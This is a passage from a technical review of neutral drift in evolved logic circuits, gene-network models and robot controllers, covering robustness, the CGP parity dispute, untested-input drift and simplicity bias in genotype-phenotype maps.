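Mihaljev and Drossel observed populations evolving toward robustness on the very broad plateau that Szejka and Drossel had explored with a single lineage. They ran their populations for 100,000 generations under selection so strong that almost all parents had the top score. When half of all offspring were mutated, about 46 of the 50 networks had the top score at any time, and the others were recent mutants that had lost it.

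A population on the plateau moves as a cluster. Without selection, two members of a population of 50 share an ancestor about 50 generations back on average, and strong selection shortens that time only slightly. Mihaljev and Drossel estimate that two networks in the same generation could therefore differ by at most about 35 connections on average, compared with the 150 connections each network had at the start. The whole cluster could move much further over time.

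The average number of inputs per node rose slowly for tens of thousands of generations and was apparently still rising when the runs ended. Mutations added and deleted connections equally often, but deletions lowered the score more often, partly because a node without inputs cannot recover from a flip. Harmful mutations did more damage in more densely connected networks, so the population's mean fitness fell slightly over the long run, even though almost every parent had a perfect score. When Mihaljev and Drossel allowed only mutations that redirect a connection, this trend disappeared.

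Populations with different mutation rates ended up in different regions of the plateau. Between rates of 0.1 and 0.7 per offspring, networks that had evolved at higher rates were more robust, meaning that they were less likely to lose fitness when mutated. The low-rate populations did not resemble earlier stages of the high-rate ones, so slower movement along the plateau does not explain the difference. Mihaljev and Drossel attribute it to a balance between two processes. Robust networks leave more offspring with the top score, while neutral mutations keep producing less robust networks. A higher mutation rate increases the advantage of the robust networks.

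This may be consistent with van Nimwegen and colleagues' finding that large populations reach the same robustness at any mutation rate, because that finding applies only once Mμ is large. Robustness in the RNA populations levelled off only at an Mμ of about 500, whereas Mμ in Mihaljev and Drossel's populations was between 5 and 35. If the Boolean networks have a similar threshold, their robustness should still depend on the mutation rate in this range.

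More robust networks tended to settle into shorter cycles, and over time the average cycle length and the share of harmful mutations rose and fell together, with a correlation of about 0.89. The reward depends only on whether a network returns to its cycle after a flip, not on the cycle's length. The mutation rate, a training setting that is not part of the reward, thus influenced how equally rewarded networks behaved.

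### Does drift help a search find better circuits?

Researchers who evolve circuits have mostly been interested in drift because it might lead to higher scores. Some of the early evidence came from multipliers. A three-bit multiplier returns the six-bit product of two three-bit numbers, so its truth table has 64 rows. Vassilev and Miller, in *Embedding Landscape Neutrality to Build a Bridge*, used neutral networks to get from the conventional design to a more efficient one, and concluded that neutrality benefits the search. Vassilev, Job and Miller (2000), in *Towards the Automatic Design of More Efficient Digital Circuits*, report an evolved three-bit multiplier with 23 two-input gates, 23.3% fewer than the best conventional design then known. Their four-bit multiplier has 57 gates, 10.9% fewer. A drifting search found these circuits, but the gate counts do not show how a search without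 drift would have done.

In 2001, Yu and Miller studied the amount of drift by evolving circuits that detect whether an even number of three inputs are on. They measured neutrality by counting the entries in which genotypes differed. According to the review *Neutrality in Evolutionary Algorithms... What do we know?*, they found that more neutrality went with a higher success rate at every mutation rate they tried.

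The hardest task in their next study, *Finding Needles in Haystacks is not Hard with Neutrality* (2002), was parity with twelve inputs, using only EQ gates, which are on when both inputs agree. Two references to the same input cancel out, so a circuit solves the task only if it refers to each of the twelve inputs an odd number of times. Every other circuit gets exactly half of the 4,096 truth-table rows right. The landscape is therefore one enormous plateau with solutions scattered over it, and the score doesn't indicate where they are.

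Yu and Miller allowed each CGP run 10,000 generations, or at most 40,000 circuits. With the best settings, just over 55% of 100 runs succeeded. Random sampling of CGP genotypes found no solution. If the search had accepted only improvements, it would have stayed at its first circuit and could have succeeded only if one round of mutation could turn that circuit into a solution.

*Finding needles in haystacks is harder with neutrality* (Collins, 2006) extended a rebuttal first published in 2005. Since the score gives no guidance, Collins compared CGP's success rate with the rate expected from sampling circuits evenly. Among all formulas with 1 to 100 EQ gates, 0.003756% are solutions. An even sample of 40,000 formulas would include at least one solution with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00003756)^40,000, or 78%. Collins also tried a simple random sampler that had no inactive gates and sampled each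 length about equally often. It found a solution about once in 5,000 attempts.

| Method, 12-input parity | Chance of success with up to 40,000 circuits |
|---|---|
| Random CGP genotypes | no solution found |
| CGP with drift, best settings | just over 55% |
| Even sampling of formulas with up to 100 gates | 78% (calculated) |
| Random formulas with every gate active | over 99% (calculated from the measured hit rate) |

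Collins attributes CGP's poor performance to its encoding. In a genotype of 100 gates, the last gate takes its inputs on average from around gate 44, that gate from around gate 16, and so on, until the chain reaches the circuit's inputs. An average genotype of this size uses only about 15 of its gates. A solution needs at least 11 active gates, but many of CGP's samples had fewer. With 1,000 gates in the genotype, the most common active size rose from 10 to 48 gates, and CGP did considerably better.

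The figure of 78% depends heavily on the upper limit of 100 gates. A solution refers to each of the twelve inputs an odd number of times, so it makes an even number of references in total and has an odd number of gates. About eleven in twelve of the formulas have exactly 100 gates, so none of these can be a solution. With a limit of 99 gates, solutions would be twelve times as common, and sampling formulas evenly would almost never fail. CGP would then look worse by comparison, but this sensitivity to the limit also makes even sampling of formulas an arbitrary yardstick.

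Collins's results are stronger evidence against the encoding than against accepting ties. CGP with drift succeeded in about half its runs, whereas independent random samples from the same encoding never did. One reason is that drift lengthened the circuits. Collins found that repeated mutation and replacement produced longer active chains than random genotypes have. Collins could not reproduce the reported 55%, and describes the work as a warning about sampling bias rather than a critique of Yu and Miller. Collins also suggests that this bias toward short circuits might help on tasks where the score rises step by step as small parts come together.

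### Later tests

A test of what drift contributes has to separate the sources of neutrality. Turner and Miller (2015), in *Neutral genetic drift*, distinguished between explicit redundancy, which comes from inactive gates, and implicit redundancy, which comes from active parts that make no difference, such as two NOT gates in a row. They found that the benefits of the two add up, which suggests that methods with only implicit redundancy may have too little redundancy to make full use of drift. They also found that drift does more than help a search escape local optima, which are genotypes that no single mutation improves.

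Vasicek obtained a different result on a different task, which was to reduce the number of gates in a working circuit without changing its function. The search started from 100 circuits, half with more than 1,000 gates. One version of the mutation operator was unrestricted. The other never changed inactive gates, never connected an active gate to an inactive one, and never changed the unused second input of a one-input gate. Each version ran 15 times on each circuit for 15 minutes.

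Vasicek measured how many of the mutations that kept the circuit working also made it smaller, leaving out the kinds of silent mutation that the restricted operator excluded. The average was 2.34% with the unrestricted operator and 2.42% with the restricted one. The restricted version did better on 75 of the circuits, by about 30% on average, and worse on the other 25, by about 9%. Results varied widely in both groups. Mutations to inactive gates also became more wasteful as the search went on, because each gate removed from the circuit left another inactive gate for mutations to hit.

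In this experiment, Vasicek tested whether changes to inactive gates help to shrink a working circuit, and found that they did not. Some drift was still possible, because both versions could accept a circuit with rewired active gates but the same function and size. Building a new function is a different problem, because the search may need to assemble parts before they are useful.

### What the dispute settled

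Several studies in the review of neutrality in evolutionary algorithms are consistent with each other once we account for the type of problem, although the review calls the results contradictory. Doerr and colleagues analysed searches over bit strings with and without an added layer of constant fitness. On a simple hill, and on a problem with one misleading peak, the layer made the expected search time exponentially longer. On a problem with two misleading peaks, it cut the time from exponential to polynomial in the length of the string. Beaudoin and colleagues similarly found that added neutrality makes hard problems easier and easy problems harder.

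Drift can help only where moving along the plateau changes what the next mutation can produce, as it does in Raman and Wagner's circuits. Harvey and Thompson pointed out that adding g unused bits to a genotype gives every phenotype a connected network of 2^g genotypes without any benefit. Toussaint gave the general condition. If all genotypes with the same phenotype produce the same mix of phenotypes when they mutate, then which of them a population contains doesn't affect how its phenotypes evolve later.

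Both sides of the dispute agreed that a search that accepts ties keeps moving when the score is flat. Collins's experiments also show that this movement tends toward certain circuit sizes. On the parity task, where only a solution affects the score, random changes lengthened the active chains in CGP's circuits, but longer chains were also more likely to break, and the sizes clustered around the point where these effects balanced. With 1,000 gates available, the largest circuit in the recorded runs used only 212.

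## What changes on inputs that are never tested

Drift matters to a user only if it changes what a controller does. When the reward fixes the response to every possible input, drift can change the wiring but not the behaviour. Most evaluations test only some inputs, and responses to the rest can change without affecting the score.

### A random walk on sixteen rows

Take the robot with four light sensors again, but with a stricter evaluator. The robot now earns a point for each of the ten tested arrangements of lamps in which it does what the example policy does, which is to drive if there is a lamp in front and none behind. The top score of 10 fixes all ten tested rows. The six untested rows remain free, so the plateau has 2⁶ = 64 controllers. (The earlier reward also left four tested rows free, but that makes no difference to the other six.)

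Start with the example policy, and let each step flip one of the sixteen rows at random. If the flip hits a tested row, the score falls and the search undoes it. If it hits an untested row, the score stays at 10 and the search keeps it. Let p be the chance that a particular untested row differs from its starting value. The next step flips that row with probability 1/16, so the chance becomes

p × 15/16 + (1 − p) × 1/16 = 1/16 + (7/8)p.

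Since p is zero at the start, after t steps it is

p = ½ (1 − (7/8)^t).

| Steps | Chance that a given untested row has changed | Expected number changed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21% | 1.2 |
| 8 | 33% | 2.0 |
| 16 | 44% | 2.6 |
| 32 | 49% | 3.0 |
| Long run | 50% | 3 |

After 16 steps, an average of one per row, about 2.6 of the six untested responses differ from the original, though the robot has scored 10 throughout. In the long run, all 64 controllers are equally likely. Larger rewards for the tested rows would not slow the drift, because the untested rows don't contribute to the score. Testing a row stops its drift and halves the number of equally rewarded controllers. Adding a trial in the dark therefore leaves 32, and testing all sixteen rows leaves one.

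If the evaluator includes the trial in the dark from the beginning, that row never changes. If the evaluator adds it after a long period of drift, half of all lineages fail it. If the evaluator adds all six missing trials then, only one lineage in 64 passes them all.

Drift does damage here only because the walk began with a policy that was right on the untested rows. If coin tosses had set those six rows, three would have been wrong on average before the first mutation. Drift would then have changed which rows were wrong, but not the expected number. The good untested behaviour that drift destroys here came from something other than the current reward, such as a designer or an earlier evaluation that included those rows.

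Drift is easiest in a truth table, because its rows can change independently. In a circuit of gates, one mutation often changes several rows, so selection on the tested rows can also prevent changes to untested ones. For example, the earlier mutation that rewired gate 1 to the right sensor changed one tested row and one untested row. Under the stricter evaluator, the change to the tested row lowers the score by a point, so the search rejects the mutation and the untested row keeps its value. Gates also make some untested responses more likely than others, generally the simpler ones, so the long-run chance of a given response need not be 50%.

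### Latent phenotypes in three-gene circuits

Payne and Wagner (2014) also tested the three-gene circuits from the earlier enumeration, which can pass through several states before they settle. They gave each circuit one required function, then started it in every state outside that function. They counted a latent phenotype whenever the circuit settled into a fixed point or cycle that was not part of the function. At least one latent phenotype appeared in 88% of the circuits required to stay in a given state and in 61% of those required to go from one state to another.

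Both percentages follow from the same count. If the circuit has to stay in 000, 8⁷ = 2,097,152 circuits qualify. One of these has no latent phenotype only if all seven other states eventually lead to 000. In that case, the arrows from each of those seven states to its successor form a tree with 000 as its root. Cayley's formula gives n^(n−2) different trees on n labelled points, so there are 8⁶ = 262,144 of these circuits, one eighth of the total. The other seven eighths, or 87.5%, have a latent phenotype.

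For a circuit that has to go from A to B, the circuits without a latent phenotype are again the 262,144 trees rooted at B, since A leads to B in all of them. They make up 39% of the plateau, which has only 672,592 circuits.

A single mutation can create a latent phenotype. In the simplest circuit that stays in 000, every state leads directly to 000. Flipping one bit in the successor of 001 can make 001 its own successor, so a circuit started there stays there. The same can happen to 010 and 100. The other 18 of the circuit's 21 neutral mutations only add one step on the way to 000.

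The figure of 88% also applies to evolving circuits. All the circuits that stay in 000 belong to one neutral network, and a single lineage that tries one mutation per generation spends equal time at each of them in the long run, wherever it started, so it spends 87.5% of its time at circuits with a latent phenotype. In a large population, the same share of circuits eventually has a latent phenotype, because the circuits in the network all have the same neutral degree and the population spreads evenly over them.

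The 61% is also a long-run chance for a single lineage, and may not apply to a large population. Circuits that go from A to B differ in neutral degree, so a large population would gather at the better connected ones. Payne and Wagner tested whether better connected circuits with several requirements have more latent phenotypes. In their main example, which has two requirements, they found a weak positive correlation of 0.13.

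They also listed every latent phenotype available on each plateau. Eight states allow 16,072 different fixed points and cycles. Of these, 2,372 occur as latent phenotypes among the circuits that stay in one given state, and 415 among the circuits that go from one given state to another. These are all the fixed points and cycles that avoid the states named in the requirement. Each plateau with a single requirement is one neutral network, so a lineage can reach every latent phenotype on it without losing the required function.

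When several requirements split a plateau into pieces, the largest piece contains every latent phenotype found on the others. In the median case, 71% of latent phenotypes occur only on the largest piece, so a lineage stuck on a small piece can reach fewer of them. Circuits separated by more mutations also tend to differ more in their latent phenotypes, with a moderate correlation of 0.35 in the same example.

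Larger circuits almost always have a latent phenotype. A circuit with N genes has 2^N states, and by the argument from trees, only one in 2^N of the circuits required to stay in a given state has no latent phenotype. For ten genes that is one in 1,024. However, the number of latent phenotypes per circuit grows slowly. Payne and Wagner sampled circuits with up to ten genes and found that those with ten had roughly twice as many latent phenotypes as those with three.

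Latent phenotypes need not be harmful, and Payne and Wagner study them as a possible source of useful new traits. If a circuit should return to 000 after any disturbance, every latent phenotype is a fault, but a circuit that always returns to 000 is itself faulty when some untested start should lead elsewhere. In both cases, selection enforced a requirement only on what happens from 000.

Untested responses can also change in a consistent direction. *The effect of scale-free topology on the robustness and evolvability* (2010) followed model gene networks through neutral mutations and measured how well they kept their behaviour when the initial conditions changed. In networks with randomly placed connections, this robustness rose modestly even when selection used only one fixed set of initial conditions and so could not reward it directly. Populations gather at genotypes that tolerate mutations,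 as the previous section described, and this would explain the rise if such networks also tend to tolerate different initial conditions. The change is an improvement for a user who wants the network to behave the same way from all initial conditions.

### Why a partial test cannot certify a circuit

Chip testers call each combination of inputs a test vector. In *The test vector problem and limitations to evolving digital circuits*, Imamura, Foster and Krings (2000) used what chip testers know about choosing test vectors to study evolved circuits. They argue that if the fitness score uses only part of the truth table, there is no efficient way to choose a part that guarantees the whole circuit is correct. They conclude that conventional evolution alone will struggle to design large circuits with such a score.

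If nothing else is known about the circuit, a partial test cannot identify its function, whichever rows are tested. For any untested row, two functions exist that differ only on that row, and they earn the same score. A partial test is enough only if other information rules out most functions. Suppose a two-input circuit is known to be an AND, OR or XOR gate. Testing inputs 01 and 11 identifies it, because AND outputs 0 then 1, OR outputs 1 both times, and XOR outputs 1 then 0. If the circuit could also be a NAND gate, these two tests no longer suffice, because NAND gives the same two outputs as XOR.

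Chip testers often know the design and look for specific manufacturing faults, such as a wire stuck at one value. An evolved circuit, however, may compute any function its gates allow, including one that is right on every truth-table row used for scoring and wrong on many others.

Random tests that played no part in selection can still give statistical evidence about untested rows. A circuit that is wrong on 1% of its rows passes 300 such tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a circuit that passes is probably right on more than 99% of rows. But a circuit that adds two 16-bit numbers has 32 inputs and 4.3 billion rows, so an error rate just under 1% would still make it wrong on about 43 million of them. A perfect score on the selection tests is weak evidence about other rows, because the search kept mutating circuits until one achieved it.

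Vasicek and Sekanina, in *How to Evolve Complex Combinational Circuits From Scratch?*, distinguish two kinds of design task. For filters, classifiers and predictors, the designer usually has correct answers for only some input combinations, so evolution uses those as a training set and the designer then checks the result on others. Arithmetic circuits have to be correct for every input combination. The usual method tests them all, but their number doubles with each added input, and Vasicek and Sekanina put the practical limit for evolving a complex circuit from scratch at about 15 inputs.

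Vasicek and Sekanina raised that limit with decision diagrams. A decision diagram checks one input at a time and branches on whether it is on or off, until a branch ends at the circuit's output. If the order of the inputs is fixed and all identical parts are merged, each function has exactly one diagram. To score a candidate, the program combines each output with the required output in a XOR gate, which is on wherever the two disagree. It then uses the diagram to count the input combinations that turn that gate on. This covers the whole truth table without checking each row. Using this score, they evolved a correct circuit from a random start, with 28 inputs and a truth table of about 268 million rows.

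Such a score covers every input, so hidden changes are impossible. The method does not work for every function, since the diagrams for multipliers grow exponentially with the number of inputs. It also needs a complete specification, which a robot's designer seldom has. In the lamp example, the designer would first have to decide what the robot should do in the dark.

### When actions determine which inputs arise

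In the cases so far, the evaluator chose the inputs. A robot that moves through a world partly determines its own inputs, because each action affects what its sensors read next. A mutation that leaves the reward unchanged can therefore add new situations to the evaluation and remove others, even though the evaluator has changed nothing.

Suppose a robot starts at a fork between two corridors of equal length, both leading to a lamp, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the lamp. Its policy has eleven rows, one for the fork and five for each corridor, and a single wrong action in a corridor makes it fail. At first every row is right, so flipping the fork row sends the robot down the other corridor without changing the reward.

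While the robot goes left, however, the five rows for the right-hand corridor are untested, and they drift. In the long run, all five are correct only 1/32 of the time. A mutation at the fork therefore usually sends the robot into a corridor it can no longer handle, and the search rejects the mutation. If each step of the search flips one random row, the robot changes corridor once every 352 steps on average. It could take the same route for hundreds of generations, then suddenly switch to the other, with a reward of 1 throughout. If something blocks the left-hand corridor before the robot switches, it is very likely to fail even if somebody turns it to face the other way.

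Memory increases the number of situations that can go untested. A controller with four sensors and four stored bits has 2⁸ = 256 combinations of sensor reading and memory state, and it can respond differently to the same reading in each memory state. An evaluation may therefore include every possible sensor reading and still miss most of these combinations. The memory states that arise depend on the controller's own rules, so a mutation can also expose a response that drifted while it was unreachable.

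### Testing one attractor at a time

Bornholdt and Sneppen (1998), in *Neutral Mutations and Punctuated Equilibrium in Evolving Genetic Networks*, built a model in which the tested situation keeps changing. Their networks have 16 on/off nodes. Each node has a lookup table with an entry for every state of the whole network, and a separate list of its input nodes. The lookup treats all other nodes as off. Nodes start with an average of one input each.

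In each step, the program draws a random starting state and runs the current network, called the mother, until it settles into an attractor, which is either a fixed point or a cycle. The program then makes a daughter by adding a connection, removing one, or doing both, and runs it from the same starting state. If the daughter reaches the same attractor, it replaces the mother. Finally, the program flips one of the million or so entries in the lookup tables, whatever the effect. These flips rarely matter because most entries are for combinations of inputs that cannot occur.

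If the current starting state does not lead to an attractor, mutations can change that attractor without consequence. The change shows up in the network's activity when a later starting state leads to the attractor. By then the mother already carries the mutation, so a daughter that inherits it still passes, because a daughter has to match only its mother and not earlier ancestors.

The same rule would give the light-sensing robot almost no protection against drift. Suppose each step flips one random row and compares parent and offspring in one randomly chosen arrangement of lamps. The comparison detects the flip only if that arrangement corresponds to the flipped row, which has a probability of 1/16. After 16 steps, about 7 of the 16 rows differ from the original on average, even though every accepted offspring matched its parent in the test. If the evaluator compared each offspring with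 the original policy in all 16 arrangements, it would reject every flip and the policy would not change.

Bornholdt and Sneppen's networks are better protected than this, because a new connection can disturb many attractors at once. The more densely connected a network is, the fewer of its mutations pass the test. The average number of inputs per node stayed low for most of the simulation. When it rose, a network could remain unchanged for a very long time, and then its connectivity might shift suddenly. The number of periods of length t without change fell roughly as 1/t², so periods twice as long were about a quarter as common. The pattern held in several variations of the simulation, including one in which the daughter network had to match its parent from two starting states.

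In Kimura's theory, and in the example of the two corridors, neutral mutations accumulate while nothing appears to happen. Bornholdt and Sneppen point out that the pauses in their networks are different, because each pause lasts until a mutation passes the test. The network does not drift during a pause, apart from the rare effect of a flipped table entry.

In their follow-up, *Robustness as an Evolutionary Principle*, Bornholdt and Sneppen used networks of 32 nodes that switch on when the sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. A daughter now had to match its mother at every step from the random start until both had completed the same cycle. Evolved networks had much shorter cycles than random networks with the same number of connections, and typically about half of their nodes never changed state during a cycle. Bornholdt and Sneppen conclude that the requirement favours simple activity.

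That conclusion depends on how the networks are counted. The test accepts a change from one network to another as readily as the reverse, so a lineage should eventually spend equal time at all networks with the same number of connections. Short cycles can still be more common if each accepted network counts once, however long it lasts, or if the runs are too short to include the longest pauses between accepted changes. The same difference exists between a lineage that waits at poorly connected genotypes and one that always takes a neutral step.

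### Evidence from evolved robots

These examples establish that responses to untested inputs can drift in simple tables and model networks. The evidence from evolved robots is much thinner.

*Boolean network robotics* (Roli, Manfroni and colleagues, 2011) describes an evolved controller very similar to those described so far. The robot starts near one corner of a square arena with a light in the opposite corner. It must approach the light until it hears a clap, then move away, so it has to remember whether the clap has occurred. The controller is a Boolean network of 20 nodes. One node receives the sound signal, four encode the direction of the light, and two drive the wheels. Each node has three inputs, chosen at random and then fixed, and an eight-row truth table.

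The search flipped one of the 160 table entries at a time and kept the change if the robot's error fell or stayed the same. Each run tried 25,000 mutations. The error was based on the share of time steps in which the robot moved in the correct direction, over 30 training positions. The robot learned the whole task in four of the 30 runs and learned only to approach the light in the rest. The four successful networks also did well from starting positions outside the training set, and the best one worked on a physical robot.

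A network of 20 nodes has 1,048,576 states, and 30 trials of 1,000 steps can visit at most 30,000 of them, less than 3%. But behaviour in all of these states depends on the same 160 table entries, 40 of which have no effect because the sensors overwrite their nodes. Each of the other 120 applies in many states, both visited and unvisited. A mutation that alters behaviour in an unvisited state will therefore often alter it in a visited one too, and the error will usually rise. This may partly explain why the successful robots coped with new positions, although these were a mild test because the arena and the light were the same.

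Roli and colleagues tested the networks from new positions only after training had ended, so they did not measure drift in behaviour. To detect drift, they would have had to repeat these tests while the training error stayed the same.

Markov Brains are another type of evolved controller built from logic gates. *Markov Brains* (2017) describes a cycle in which the program writes sensor readings into a set of on/off states, the gates update those states, and the program reads the agent's action from some of them. States that persist between updates can serve as memory. According to *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits* (2018), the genome is a sequence of bytes that specifies the gates, their connections and their logic tables. Mutations can therefore be silent, visible or hidden, as in the gate version of the light-sensing robot.

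In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, researchers evolved 100 populations of Markov Brains for 10,000 generations to detect motion. In 98 of them, the best circuit reached a perfect score, using from 4 to 17 gates. The researchers then removed gates one at a time to see which ones the score depended on. The range in gate counts is good evidence that equally rewarded circuits can differ in structure. It does not measure drift, because it compares the end points of separate populations, which may have differed since long before they reached the top score. Circuits with different gates can also respond identically, as the swap of NAND for NOR showed. Evolutionary runs can be long enough for drift to matter. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* describes similar controllers, with memory elements, that evolved for 60,000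 generations.

Tom Smith, Phil Husbands and Michael O'Shea came closer to observing drift in a robot, although their controllers were neural networks with continuous activity rather than Boolean circuits. The robot had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square under changing light. In *Neutral Networks in an Evolutionary Robotics Search Space* (2001), they report that the population moved significantly through the space of genotypes while its score stayed flat.

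The flat period in the run lasted from about generation 100 to generation 477. Because the scores were noisy, a test was needed to show that this period was neutral. *Evolvability, Neutrality and Search Difficulty*, a longer account of the same run, describes how one genotype was evaluated 10,000 times and the best of every 50 scores was taken. These best scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was wide enough to account for the variation in the population's best score over the whole period. The population's centre eventually moved about as far from its initial position as two random genotypes are from each other on average.

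A range that wide could also hide real differences. A running average of the best scores suggests that the population stayed at about 0.25 until generation 100 and then moved to about 0.30. Both levels are within the range that a single genotype can produce. When scores are noisy, a change in behaviour that slightly raises or lowers the average reward can spread almost as if it were neutral.

In *Neutral Networks and Evolvability with Complex Genotype-Phenotype Mapping* (2001), Smith and colleagues tested whether the movement made the population better at finding improvements. They scored 100,000 mutants of the best genotype from each generation. While the population's score was flat, the shares of good and bad mutants showed no long-term trend. They also restarted evolution several times from populations saved at generations 100, 200, 300, 400 and 477. The median time to a perfect score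 ranged from 932 to 1,597 generations, with no significant difference between the five populations. They concluded that the population was not doing anything useful while its score was flat.

None of these measurements describes how the robot moved. Two robots would have the same score if they covered the same fraction of the distance to the triangle by different routes, or if they behaved identically in the evaluation but differently when they saw a circle. The genotypes changed a great deal during the flat period, but the experiment does not show whether the behaviour did.

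Researchers could measure hidden drift with the equipment they already had. They would save the controllers from one lineage throughout a period of flat fitness and run each in the same new situations, repeating the trials to average out noise. If the controllers' behaviour increasingly differed from that of the first, this would be direct evidence of hidden drift. Comparing them with a second group of lineages that were also rewarded in the new situations would show how much of that change selection can prevent.

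## Which of the equally rewarded functions drift favours

Drift eventually makes a lookup table's untested responses random, because there is only one table for each way of filling them in. In logic circuits and neural networks, however, some functions have far more genotypes than others. A single lineage that tries one mutation per generation spends equal time at every genotype in its neutral network, so it spends most of its time on the functions with the most genotypes.

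### Counting small circuits

Suppose two gates control the robot's motor, and each is an AND, OR, NAND or NOR gate. Gate 1 takes both inputs from the four sensors and may use the same sensor twice. Gate 2 can also take inputs from gate 1, and gate 2's output switches on the motor. Gate 1 has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible settings and gate 2 has 5 × 5 × 4 = 100, which makes 6,400 circuits.

| The robot drives if there is … | Two-gate circuits |
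|---|---|
| a lamp in front | 168 |
| a lamp in front and one behind | 152 |
| (it never drives) | 128 |
| a lamp in front and none behind (the example policy) | 16 |
| a lamp in front, unless there are lamps both behind and to the right | 4 |
| a lamp in front or behind, but not both | 0 |

The first rule is common because it needs only one gate. An AND or OR gate with both inputs wired to the front sensor copies that sensor. If gate 2 does this, gate 1 can have any of its 64 settings, which gives 128 circuits. The other 40 use both gates. The last rule in the table is XOR, which needs three gates.

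The stricter evaluator checks ten arrangements of lamps against the example policy. The only two-gate circuits that score 10 are the 16 that produce this policy, so their untested responses cannot drift. With a table, 64 policies would have this score.

A third gate gives drift some room. Let gate 3 control the motor and take its inputs from the sensors or from either earlier gate. The robot could now follow the example policy except that it stays put when there are lamps in front, to the right and to the left. No trial includes that arrangement, so this policy also scores 10. It has 16 three-gate circuits, all of which need every gate. The example policy has at least 2,624, because each of its 16 two-gate designs leaves one gate idle, and the idle gate has 100 possible settings if it is gate 2 and 64 if it is gate 1. One rewiring leads from the more complicated policy to the example policy,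 but a drifting lineage spends at least 164 times as long at the example policy. (These circuits belong to two neutral networks, since no neutral step turns an AND gate at the output into a NOR gate, but the ratio is at least 164 in both.)

The differences grow in larger systems. In *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022) sampled a billion six-instruction programs that compute functions of three inputs with the same four types of gate. There are 256 such functions, and 17 of them never appeared. Almost 109 million programs always returned FALSE. One function that needs a single instruction had 46 million programs, while two functions that need at least four instructions had 3,130 and 772.

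### Why complex outputs are rare

The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a thousand zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Printing a typical string of a thousand coin tosses takes a program about as long as the string itself.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, explain why complex outputs tend to have few genotypes. Let P(x) be the share of genotypes that produce output x. Anyone who knows the rules of the map and the length of the genotypes can run through all genotypes and list every output with its share. A standard code then assigns short codewords to common outputs, using about log₂(1/P(x)) bits for output x. An output with one in 1,024 of the genotypes, for example, gets a codeword of about ten bits. The rules and the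 codeword together describe x completely, so its complexity K(x) cannot exceed log₂(1/P(x)) plus a constant c for the rules. Rearranged, this gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c).

If a complex output were common, it would have a short codeword, and so it would not be complex.

No program can compute K(x) in general. Dingle and colleagues replace it with a measure K̃(x) based on how far a compression algorithm can shorten the output, and use the approximate bound

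P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x. They tested it on systems including RNA folding, a model of the daily rhythm in cells and a model of plant growth. For RNA molecules of 55 letters, fewer than 0.1% of the shapes account for half of all sequences.

The argument holds only if the rules are simple compared with the outputs. Dingle and colleagues also tried a map defined by a 32 × 32 grid of random +1s and −1s. This map strongly favoured some outputs, but it did not favour simple ones, because the grid takes a long description and its details determine which outputs are common.

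The bound is only an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. The robot that never drives has the simplest possible truth table, sixteen zeros, yet fewer two-gate circuits produce it than produce the robot that follows its front sensor. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple genotypes. Few genotypes are that simple, which limits the share that can produce such outputs.

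### Generalising from part of a truth table

Imamura and colleagues argued that scoring a circuit on only part of its truth table cannot guarantee that the circuit is correct. McGregor (2005), in *How Do Evolved Digital Logic Circuits Generalise Successfully?*, found that circuits evolved for binary arithmetic can still give correct outputs for inputs that never came up during evolution. The two results are compatible because a method can often work without guaranteeing a correct circuit.

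McGregor's explanation, offered as speculation, is that arithmetic has a regular structure and random circuits are not optimal, presumably meaning that they usually have more gates than their functions need. A function that adds correctly in the tested rows but gives arbitrary outputs elsewhere needs extra gates for the exceptions, so fewer circuits of a given size compute it, as with the robot's three-gate circuits. The explanation assumes that evolution explores the space of circuits with relatively little bias, and McGregor reports further experiments that support it.

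Circuit designers deliberately fill in the open rows of a truth table to get a simpler formula. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) describes Espresso, a program that does this. The simplest formula that fits the robot's ten tested rows is "front and not back", which is also the example policy. Evolution can reach the same policy without any rule that prefers simple formulas.

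### Number of genotypes and robustness

McGregor's assumption holds only approximately, because a large population gathers at robust genotypes instead of spreading evenly over its neutral network. This bias can conflict with the bias toward functions with many genotypes. In the earlier chain A–B–C, suppose that A and C compute one function and B computes another with the same reward. The function shared by A and C has two thirds of the genotypes, so a single lineage that tries one mutation per generation spends two thirds of its time there. In a large population with many mutants, only 59% of individuals compute that function, because B has more neutral neighbours. A lineage that always takes a neutral step spends 50% of its time there.

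More often the two biases favour the same functions, because functions with many genotypes also tend to be robust. *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve* gives a relation that holds approximately in many systems. If a phenotype has a share f of all genotypes of length ℓ written in k letters, its average robustness is about

1 + log_k(f)/ℓ.

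For the three-gene circuits that must stay in 000, f is 1/8, k is 2 and ℓ is 24, which gives exactly their robustness of 87.5%. If the same number of circuits were scattered at random, only about 12.5% of their mutations would be neutral. Wright and Laue found the same kind of relation in circuits of logic gates in *Evolving complexity is hard* (2023), where robustness rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of circuits per function. They conclude that evolution has difficulty finding complex functions, partly because those functions are rare and not very robust.

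### Neural networks with random weights

A neural network's weights can be treated as its genotype. Because weights vary continuously, the number of genotypes for a function is replaced by a volume, the share of weight settings that produce that function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated these volumes for networks with seven on/off inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. Seven inputs give a truth table of 128 rows, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). If all of them were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different functions.

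Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and found that some functions came up very often, all of them simple. The probability of a function was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common function was about a tenth as likely as the most common. If the same pattern holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because a sample of ten billion cannot measure probabilities much below one in ten billion.

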